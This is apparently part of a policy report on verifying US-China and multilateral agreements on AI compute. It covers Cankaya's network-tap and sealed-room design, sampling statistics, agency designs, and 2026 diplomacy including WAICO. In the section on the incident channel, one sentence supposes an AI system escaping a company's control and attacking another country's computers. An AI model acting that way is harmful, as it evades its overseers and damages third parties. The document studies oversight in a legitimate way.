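### A design for two sides that distrust each other

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way around this problem. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that favours international limits on AI. The proposal is a working draft meant to attract corrections, and nobody has built the whole system.

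The design assumes that each government would like to cheat and to steal the other's secrets, but doesn't want to be caught doing either. Verification therefore only has to catch cheating often enough to deter it. If a secret training run were worth $1 billion to a government and exposure would cost it $5 billion, a chance of detection above 20% should deter it.

Each country would install the system in the other's data centres. If the United States were checking a Chinese data centre, it would work like this:

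1. China declares the data centre and accepts continuous physical monitoring. Cameras or guards record who enters and which machines they touch. American sensors listen for radio signals that could secretly carry data out, but they can send only an alarm.
2. Engineers divide the AI chips into groups, perhaps of a few hundred, and put a network tap on the cables that connect each group to the outside. The tap copies all the traffic, including customers' requests and the AI model's answers.
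3. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the traffic from its hash, but changing a single character of the traffic would produce a different hash.
4. The Americans receive only the hashes. China keeps the traffic and a log of what each part was for. It is now committed to one version of events, because it can't invent other traffic that would match the same hashes.
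5. Later, the Americans choose hashes at random. China must feed the matching traffic into a sealed room in the data centre, which contains three small computer clusters. China trusts one of them, the United States trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
6. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the AI computation again to see if it gives the recorded result, and looks for anything the agreement prohibits. If the clusters agree, both governments receive the verdict. When nothing is wrong, this can be just a list of the hashes checked.

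If China can't produce matching traffic, it fails the check. If the second run gives a different result, China may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree, no verdict is released and an investigation begins. Cankaya leaves open how that investigation would work, because it is partly a political question.

An American tap in a Chinese data centre would resemble the relay stations in Iraq that contained hidden antennas, except that China would see everything the tap sent. A splitter would give China a copy of the signal, and China would calculate the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap had sent nothing else. A Chinese relay would then convert the light in the cable into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light's colour, and send it on in batches or at random times. A second splitter would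 return a copy to the American equipment so that the Americans could tell if the relay had changed anything.

The two sides would only have to agree on simple parts such as the splitter, which is two glass fibres fused together and can be examined under a microscope. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on building complex chips that both governments would trust. Chipmakers can add a hidden flaw without adding or moving any circuits, and even an electron microscope would have trouble finding it. Arms-control engineers spent three decades trying to build nuclear inspection electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

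Rerunning AI computations requires fast chips, which neither side could fully trust. The American cluster would therefore use a simple, trusted processor to send the work to a fast, untrusted chip. The chip wouldn't receive the result China had claimed, so it couldn't just copy it.

Rounding is also a problem. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. For its results to be reproduced exactly, China would have to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has used such details to reproduce one small model's results exactly, but hasn't yet made the method efficient.

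### How much random checks can prove

If a share *p* of computations breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks will find at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of computations are violations, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% are, it takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so the method could be affordable.

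But a small percentage can still be a lot of computing. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day. If 17 million of these broke the rules, 3,000 checks would have a 5% chance of missing them all. A single request for help with a biological weapon would almost certainly go unnoticed. The method is better suited to catching large violations, such as a prohibited training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. But training is harder to monitor, because the chips exchange far more data with each other than they do when answering requests. The inspectors would need either faster taps or much larger groups of chips.

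False alarms could be a serious problem too. If one honest computation in 10,000 failed its check for technical reasons, 3,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three days. If the Americans treated every failure as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they accepted every Chinese explanation, China could cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the two sides to use tests to learn the usual causes of false alarms, and to agree on a procedure for investigating any other failures.

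Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof would let China prove it had done a computation correctly without showing the data to any American machine. Using published results for a fairly small model, Cankaya estimates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet in the example, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs were valid, the Americans could be 95% confident that violations made up less than 0.028% of the total. A model 100 times larger would probably need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs. These proofs can't yet reproduce the rounding exactly, and the standard versions require China to reveal the basic structure of its model.

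### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Cankaya's design works only in data centres that the inspectors know about, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also covers hidden ones. It divides verification into four questions: whether the declared computing happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether a known data centre did anything undeclared, and whether there are any hidden data centres.

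It proposes six layers of checks, each intended to answer all four questions. The layers are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If a government defeated one layer, the others might still catch it.

Inspectors could look for hidden data centres by tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them. This would be much easier for new chips than for the millions already sold.

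The layers that rely on people work better when more people would have to keep the secret. Meta named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 model, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. But a government might need only a small, carefully chosen group, especially as AI does more of the engineering. An employee who told a foreign inspector about a violation could also face prosecution at home, so both governments would have to make employees a credible promise not to punish whistleblowers.

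| | Cankaya's design | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Individual computations in declared data centres | Computing by thousands of chips over several months, in declared or hidden data centres |
| What it leaves unproven | That there are no hidden data centres, that the equipment was installed securely and that no data can get around the taps | That the technical layers would resist a determined state, or that staff would reveal a violation |
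| Readiness | Some parts exist, but important ones need building and testing. The goal is installation within weeks or months | Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, while the technical layers need substantial research |
| Cost | The goal is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1% | External checks might need millions of devices. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion |

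The cost and installation time figures in Cankaya's design are requirements that engineers would have to meet, not forecasts.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also concluded that most technical methods needed years of research, although inspectors could start counting chips immediately. They suggested a simpler way to prevent large training runs: limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside, so it could still answer customers' questions but couldn't efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a model. Inspectors would need to check the cables but wouldn't have to see any code. The limit would require less trust than rerunning computations, but it would also prevent permitted training runs that needed more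 than one group.

### What reciprocity would solve

Mutual verification would answer the complaint that the United States exempts itself. It would also discourage unreasonable demands, as it does between Argentina and Brazil. Each side would still have to reveal where its data centres were, which could help the other choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

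Equal inspections wouldn't give China equal access to chips, because the United States could continue to restrict exports while both sides obeyed the agreement. A limit on total computing power could be even worse for China if it froze the American lead. A limit on the size of each training run would be easier for China to accept, since both countries could train models of the same size.

Equal numbers of checks wouldn't give equal assurance either. Random checks limit cheating to a percentage of each country's compute, and 1% of American compute would be about five times as much as 1% of Chinese compute. To rule out the same amount of hidden computing, China would need about 1,500 checks in the United States for every 300 American checks in China. Such a rule would be fair, though American companies might complain about it.

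Cankaya's system would ease only some of China's suspicions about Nvidia chips. It doesn't depend on Nvidia's secret keys, and each side would judge the evidence with its own processors. The taps might even help China spot unexplained messages from Nvidia chips, because the traffic leaving a group of chips should follow from the traffic that entered it. The taps would be much less useful against a shutdown command hidden in incoming traffic. The United States wouldn't have the same worry, since it doesn't rely on Chinese AI chips.

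The two countries' intelligence would also be unequal. The United States has more satellites, and it has allies throughout the chip supply chain, so it might be better at finding hidden data centres. China could learn a lot from American newspapers, planning applications and company accounts, but little about a secret government site. It might therefore want more inspections than the United States did.

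Americans, for their part, fear that inspections would expose more of their secrets than China's because American companies are ahead. In Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that even a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump making a similar argument in September 2026: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

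The taps would address much of this, because the raw traffic would never leave the data centre. The sealed rooms would be a greater risk, because they would contain AI models and customers' data next to computers supplied by the other side. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. A sealed room in every data centre would also create more places to guard. Reciprocity would expose both countries to this risk, but the country with better models would have more to lose.

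### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the May meeting in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, as reported in The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower aim of keeping advanced models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. The two governments can cooperate on that without inspecting each other.

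In July, former American officials argued that the talks would show Washington how far Chinese AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They wanted to persuade Americans that the talks were worthwhile, but a Chinese official could read the same argument as a reason to reveal very little.

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other about AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). At the summit they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits in November. The American and Chinese statements, as CBS News reported them, largely matched, except that the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's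 preferred term.

An incident channel can be useful without verification. If an American company lost control of an AI system that then attacked Chinese computers, Washington would want to convince Beijing that the attack was an accident. But the channel relies on governments to report their own failures, so silence wouldn't prove that nothing had gone wrong. If the two countries later agreed to inspections, they could also use the channel to discuss failed checks before accusing each other of cheating.

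The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump called them "joint guardrails" the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two sides would negotiate them.

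Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the broader Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

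According to these reports, neither government mentioned verification at any of the three meetings. That isn't surprising this early in the talks, and governments sometimes discuss inspections privately first. But the promise Bessent described would be particularly hard to verify. A network tap in a military data centre could record an AI system recommending an attack, but it couldn't show whether an officer had considered the recommendation or approved it without thinking. Neither country is likely to let the other tap its military computers anyway.

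The meetings didn't reduce the dispute over chips. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad, while it was discussing shared safety rules with Beijing.

### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Chinese officials have mostly talked about principles for cooperation on AI. In late September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said it should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity. He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Mutual inspections would fit the principle of reciprocity, but Beijing might still reject them.

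Some Chinese scientists have supported verification more directly. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a statement with Western researchers. The statement called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by AI developers and potentially by other states. They signed as individuals, so this isn't evidence of government policy, but it shows that prominent Chinese scientists can support verification publicly.

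Others doubt American motives. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage AI risks with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, is likely to choose experts who agree with the government, but Trump and Bessent have said much the same. Bessent said the agreement on military AI wouldn't affect competition between the two countries and that American laboratories had to stay ahead.

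China has made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons, refusing to join American and Russian arms-control talks and saying that its arsenal is much smaller. Chinese experts have also argued that secrecy protects the weaker side, because an enemy that doesn't know where all the weapons are can't be sure of destroying them. The same reasoning could make China reluctant to reveal how many AI chips it has. If it had fewer than the Americans thought, it would look weak, and if it had more, Washington might tighten export controls.

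But China doesn't reject mutual inspection in principle. In 1997 it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limited military forces near their shared borders and allowed China and the other four countries to inspect each other. China accepted foreign military inspectors when the limits were mutual and it gained a safer border in return, although relations with Russia were improving at the time and counting tanks reveals less than examining AI computations.

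Chinese regulators also inspect AI developers at home. Technology analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. Neither Chinese rules nor American law gives independent evaluators continuing access while a company trains a model. Under mutual verification, both governments would therefore give a foreign rival access that they don't yet require companies to give independent evaluators at home.

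### The countries left out

Other countries might benefit from an agreement between the United States and China without taking part in it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a country with weak intelligence agencies could rely on the two rivals to watch each other, because each would want to catch the other cheating. By Kydd's reasoning, Brazil could believe a US statement that China was complying.

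Mutual verification can reassure other countries only while the United States and China remain rivals. Suppose Brazil thinks there is a 20% chance that China is cheating, and that American inspectors would detect cheating 90% of the time and never make a false accusation. If the inspectors found nothing, Brazil's estimate should fall to about 2%. But if Brazil also thought there was a 25% chance that the two governments had secretly agreed to overlook each other's violations, its estimate should fall only to about 8%. Publishing the results wouldn't help much if both governments had a reason to falsify them.

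Other countries could also object to the rules themselves. Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to Global Times. The two countries might set limits that suited their own companies, or exempt their own armies while restricting everyone else's. Countries that had no say in the rules would have the complaint Scharpf describes, even if the inspections were honest.

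Excluded states made this complaint about nuclear agreements. In 1963 China called the partial test ban a fraud by which the nuclear powers hoped to preserve their monopoly. West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained in 1967 of "nuclear complicity" between Washington and Moscow as they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany was an American ally, so distrust of the United States alone doesn't explain his reaction. China and West Germany both eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although China did so as a recognised nuclear power.

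The danger of joint domination could be greater for AI, because the two powers would also have to control what happened elsewhere. If Chinese companies could rent enough chips in Malaysia or the Gulf, a limit on data centres in China would achieve little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests using export controls to keep AI chips in cooperative countries. A country that dislikes American conditions can now at least threaten to buy from Huawei, but it would lose that option if Washington and Beijing imposed the same conditions.

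China would have to explain why it was helping to impose such a system. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in November 2025 Xi promoted a world organisation for AI cooperation and said AI should benefit people in all countries, while the United States rejected regulation through international bodies. A private agreement with Washington would make Xi's position less convincing in Africa and Southeast Asia.

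Another country, such as Singapore or Switzerland, could play a small but useful role by supplying the third cluster in Cankaya's sealed room. The United States and China could then get a clean verdict on a sampled computation only if that country's computers confirmed it. The country would learn little about either side's secrets, since the raw data would stay in the room. But it could judge only the samples the two powers chose, under rules they had written, and it couldn't tell whether they had agreed to leave some data centres out.

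## Proposals for a multilateral verifier

A country that supplied the third cluster for an American-Chinese agreement would still have no say in the agreement's rules. It would have a vote in an international agency, which scientists, lawyers and AI companies have all proposed. The UN has set up two bodies on AI, but neither can inspect a data centre. China has founded a third organisation, whose members have promised to cooperate on AI but have not promised to check each other.

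### What the UN's scientific advisers proposed

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) describes how verification might work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The board's scientists advise the UN secretary-general, but they wrote the brief as independent experts, so it isn't UN policy.

The Board thinks nobody can yet reliably verify what happens inside an AI model. But outsiders could check how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, how much of it goes to training, and whether the developer has run the safety tests it promised. They could do this through audits, software records that are hard to falsify, features built into the chips, and protection for employees who report violations.

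In the brief's most concrete proposal, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before giving access. Governments could later require a licence, so that only registered developers from participating countries could rent large amounts of compute. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities to prevent money laundering.

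This should work reasonably well for developers that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Google and Meta own data centres, so the company confirming the notice would often be the one that was supposed to send it. Developers could also rent chips in countries that hadn't joined. The Board raises that problem for location checks, and it applies equally to notices.

Features built into the chips wouldn't depend on a cloud company's honesty, and the Board thinks they would be particularly useful when rivals can't agree on an auditor. But experts disagree about whether they would work between governments. Estimates of what it would take to reach production at scale range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to it being impossible. Sealed meters for power and network traffic could be added to existing data centres, though they couldn't show what the chips were computing.

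The Board also suggests that rival countries could jointly build and guard "neutral data centers" for the most sensitive work, and it wants several countries to audit any verification equipment for backdoors. A joint audit would address China's complaint about Nvidia better than Nvidia's own denial did, although auditors would still have trouble finding a flaw hidden in a complex chip.

### What the UN's AI bodies can do

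In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel's 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They assess evidence and publish reports but don't set or enforce rules, according to The Next Web (2026). Their main task is to write an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts (United Nations University, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, 2025).

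The General Assembly approved the panel's members by a large majority in February 2026, over strong objections from the United States (LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). If the US government objects even to a panel of scientists writing reports, it is unlikely to welcome international inspectors.

The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first findings just before the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel warned that poorer countries might be unable to build, inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on. That would also weaken them in an international agency, because a government without its own engineers has to rely on others to interpret the evidence, even if it has a vote.

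The Dialogue gives governments, companies and others a place to discuss AI, but it can't bind any of them. The panel could be more useful to a future verifier, because its experts could establish what each verification method detects and how often it fails, much as an international group of seismologists did before the test ban treaty.

Later that month, in a paper for a UN meeting on cybersecurity, China said that all countries have the right to "independently choose their paths of digital intelligent technology development" (quoted in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). This view of sovereignty allows inspections that a country has agreed to, but it is harder to reconcile with tracking software that a foreign supplier makes a condition of sale. A government could also cite it to refuse a surprise inspection under a treaty it had signed.

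### Three designs for an agency

In 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. The new agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and test whether the project met safety standards.

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a less intrusive body the same year in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would supervise AI developers, and the organisation would check whether the regulators met an international standard. Members could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell chips to those countries.

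One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' anti-money-laundering laws and publishes lists of the countries that fall short. The table compares the two designs with the UN advisers' licensing idea. For the first two designs, it uses the procedures of the IAEA and the FATF, which a new agency wouldn't have to copy exactly.

| | Inspectorate like the IAEA | Certifier like the FATF | Licensing through cloud companies |
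|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that accepts inspection | States whose regulators agree to be assessed | Participating governments, with developers registering |
| Staff | International civil servants | A small secretariat, with assessors lent by governments | Cloud companies do most of the checking |
| Votes | A board of 35 states, usually by simple majority | Consensus | The Board left politics out of its brief |
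| Funding | Member governments, with richer ones paying more | Member governments | Not settled |
| Who holds the data | The agency | Mostly national regulators | Cloud companies, with notices going to a government or an international body |
| Appeals | Arbitration for some disputes, but not over a finding by the board | A country can answer a draft report before the members adopt it | Not settled |
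| Leading powers | Exempt, if the agency copied the nuclear treaty | Same standard as everyone else | Same rules, but the largest cloud companies are American |

In 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a more drastic treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU requires developers to notify it. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

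That agreement would bind both the United States and China, which addresses the complaint about exemptions. But a threshold of 16 H100s would bring inspectors into many university laboratories, including some in countries that had no part in the race between them. Those countries would have good reason to want a vote.

### How an accusation would go through

Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare any training run above 10²⁵ operations, and Indonesia has joined. The United States claims that a data centre near Jakarta with 10,000 H100s ran at full power for a month and secretly trained a model for a Chinese company. The operator says it was serving ordinary customers.

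Under the IAEA model, Washington would give its satellite images and electricity estimates to the agency. Inspectors would visit the site, ask for workload records and compare them with the power bills. If nine days of records were missing and the operator couldn't explain why, the head of the agency would report this to the board. Indonesia could defend itself before the board, but couldn't take its finding to arbitration. The board could then refer the case to the UN Security Council, where China could veto any penalty. Indonesia would have had a fair hearing from neutral inspectors, but the United States might get a finding in its favour that had no consequences.

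A certifier's assessors would ask whether Indonesia's regulator had the legal power to inspect the data centre and had used it, not whether the run took place. If the regulator had investigated and fined the company, Indonesia could keep its certificate even though the accusation was true. It could lose the certificate over a false accusation if the regulator had no such power and Indonesia didn't change its laws in the time allowed. Other members might then stop selling it chips, which would harm the whole country because of a weakness in its law.

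The licensing system would catch careless companies but would often miss determined ones. Investigators would look for the missing notice. If the operator's records showed a month-long training run for a customer who had sent none, they would resolve the case within days, and the operator could lose its right to buy chips. But if the operator had recorded the run as thousands of small jobs for different customers, its files would contain nothing suspicious.

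Indonesia would probably prefer the certifier, because its own officials would keep the data. The United States would probably prefer the inspectorate if it only wanted to know the truth about one data centre. If it wanted to punish violations, it might prefer the certifier, since members could restrict trade without asking the Security Council.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed an international AI organisation in 2025. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argued that the organisation should become a treaty body with the authority to set common safety standards and monitor compliance, but the one China founded does much less.

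Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories.

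WAICO has a council and a secretariat. India's World, a foreign-affairs magazine, lists its work as technical standards, interoperability, open-source software, coordination with the UN, and helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The list doesn't include inspecting data centres. According to Kazakhstan's summary of the agreement, published by the legal news site Zakon.kz, the agreement also limits WAICO's work on governance and safety to civilian purposes.

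China became the first country to ratify the agreement in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational.

Reactions have mostly followed existing alliances. UN secretary-general António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said AI couldn't be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". These quotes come from a Chinese state-media report in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), which left out any criticism he may have made. No G7 or EU member signed, and Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*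 (2026) reports that India stayed out.

Washington was more hostile. By August it was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they couldn't belong to both the American and the Chinese camp. Companies from five countries now need American chip licences, and three of those countries, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, are founding members of WAICO. The other two, Singapore and Thailand, were not founders, and there is no evidence that BIS chose the three because of their membership. But their governments may still see a connection.

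WAICO appeals partly because of a suspicion that rich countries use safety rules to keep technology to themselves. The Indian Express's *In China's creation of new global AI body* gives a recent example. A month earlier, Anthropic had suddenly shut down two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for everyone who wasn't American. A government whose companies had started using those models would have had a practical reason to want another source of AI, whatever it thought of Beijing.

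### Would countries trust a Chinese verifier more?

WAICO's membership is weak evidence that many countries would accept Chinese leadership of verification, because members give up very little by signing the agreement. They may get training and technology, and they don't have to let anyone into their data centres. Vietnam signed even though it has a long territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea and its elites have more confidence in the United States than elites in most neighbouring countries do.

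The polls suggest that a Chinese verifier would face more distrust than an American one in most places. In Pew's 2025 survey, median trust in China to regulate AI was ten points lower than median trust in the United States. But among the four WAICO founders surveyed, China was more trusted than the United States in Indonesia and South Africa, and the two were almost level in Kenya and Brazil.

Host states would also have the same reasons to distrust a Chinese inspectorate. It could accuse countries friendly to Taiwan more readily than countries friendly to China. It could also pass what it learned to Chinese intelligence, and there has already been a report of data leaving the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters at night. China has less power to cut countries off, because few of them depend on Chinese AI chips, but it would lose this advantage as a verifier if Huawei became a major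 exporter.

WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and China keeps the official copy of its treaty and its members' notifications. This is normal for a host country, but many countries would worry if an agency with the same arrangement also stored their workload records. Beijing could test whether its partners trusted it by offering to let WAICO inspectors into Chinese data centres first. If the inspectors came from Brazil and Kenya and could publish their findings, China would have allowed inspections that the United States has not offered to allow.

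WAICO might influence verification without inspecting anything. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that the organisation needs no formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. If its members adopted a common standard for how chips report their location or who may see those reports, a later verification agency might have to work with that standard.

### The American case against global rules

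On 19 November 2026, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI and that the United States wouldn't allow anything that controlled or stifled it. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold back the United States in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

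Part of this argument is strong. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a limit on compute would fall mainly on them. An agency that gave every country one vote could let governments with no AI industry set that limit, and many of those governments aren't elected. Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy depends on the consent of democratic states, and by that standard an American voter could fairly object to rules that Belarus or Myanmar had helped to write.

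The argument about the race with China is a weaker objection to verification. A limit would put the United States at a disadvantage if Americans obeyed it and the Chinese didn't. Good inspectors would reduce that risk, but bad ones would increase it, because American newspapers and courts would probably expose American violations while Chinese violations might stay hidden. Trump's concern is therefore a reason to insist on a capable agency, though he hasn't presented it that way.

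He seems to oppose a body in which other countries could outvote the United States, but he doesn't reject every international arrangement. The day after the speech, he talked about "joint guardrails" with China. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, its supply-chain group, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure.

Singapore's experience shows why US partners might want a multilateral verifier. The day after Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, BIS released the rule that requires licences for chips going there, so being a partner evidently didn't exempt it from rules that Washington wrote alone.

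None of the declaration's ten signatories was a founding member of WAICO. An agency that grew out of either group would start without the country leading the other group and most of that country's partners. The UN includes both groups, but either leading country could veto enforcement through the Security Council.

### Slowness, leaks, vetoes and American companies

International agencies can be slow. The IAEA's board normally meets about five times a year, and it took 15 months to go from finding Iran in breach of its obligations to reporting it to the Security Council. The imaginary data centre near Jakarta needed 29 days for its training run. Licensing could avoid this delay for rented chips, because the check would happen before the chips were switched on, without waiting for a vote. It wouldn't help with a data centre that nobody has declared.

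Leaks become more likely as more governments see the data. If each government with access had a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with two governments and about 51% with 35. The agency could avoid much of this risk by keeping the raw data from its members and giving them only its findings.

The verifier could also try to avoid collecting the data. With confidential computing, a security feature in recent chips, a developer and an inspector agree on a test and each supplies a private input, such as the developer's model and the inspector's questions. The chip runs the test and reveals only the result. The UN advisers think this already works for some purposes, but they doubt that it would keep every government out. Neutral data centres might be safer if the countries guarding them actually watched each other.

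Proposals usually rely on certification to avoid the Security Council veto, since each member can apply the penalties itself. But if the certifying body decides by consensus, any member can block a decision. The Financial Action Task Force, which works by consensus, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine's repeated requests over the next two years to blacklist Russia failed. Majority voting would remove this veto, but it would also revive the American objection to being outvoted.

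The hardest problem may be an agency's dependence on American companies for engineers and records, including Nvidia's record of which buyer first received each chip. A treaty could oblige the United States to make its companies hand over the records, but it could stop complying at any time, and the agency might not be able to tell whether the records were complete. Manufacturers in other countries could supply the UN advisers' power and traffic meters, which would reduce this dependence, but the meters would give the agency much less information.

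An AI verification agency could also depend on the major powers for money. If it divided its costs by the UN's current scale, the United States would owe 22% of its budget and China 20%, so either could cripple it by not paying. Governments could instead charge a levy on AI chips. A 0.1% levy on Nvidia's recent sales would raise about $100 million a quarter, not far short of the test-ban organisation's annual spending. But most of the money would pass through one American company, and Congress would have to approve the levy.

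Other governments could start a small agency without the United States or China. It would cover only about a tenth of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, so it couldn't do much to prevent a dangerous race. It could still train inspectors from countries that have none, test meters in data centres whose owners volunteered, and publish how often its checks went wrong. If Washington and Beijing ever wanted a third party to confirm their findings, the agency would already have a record they could examine.
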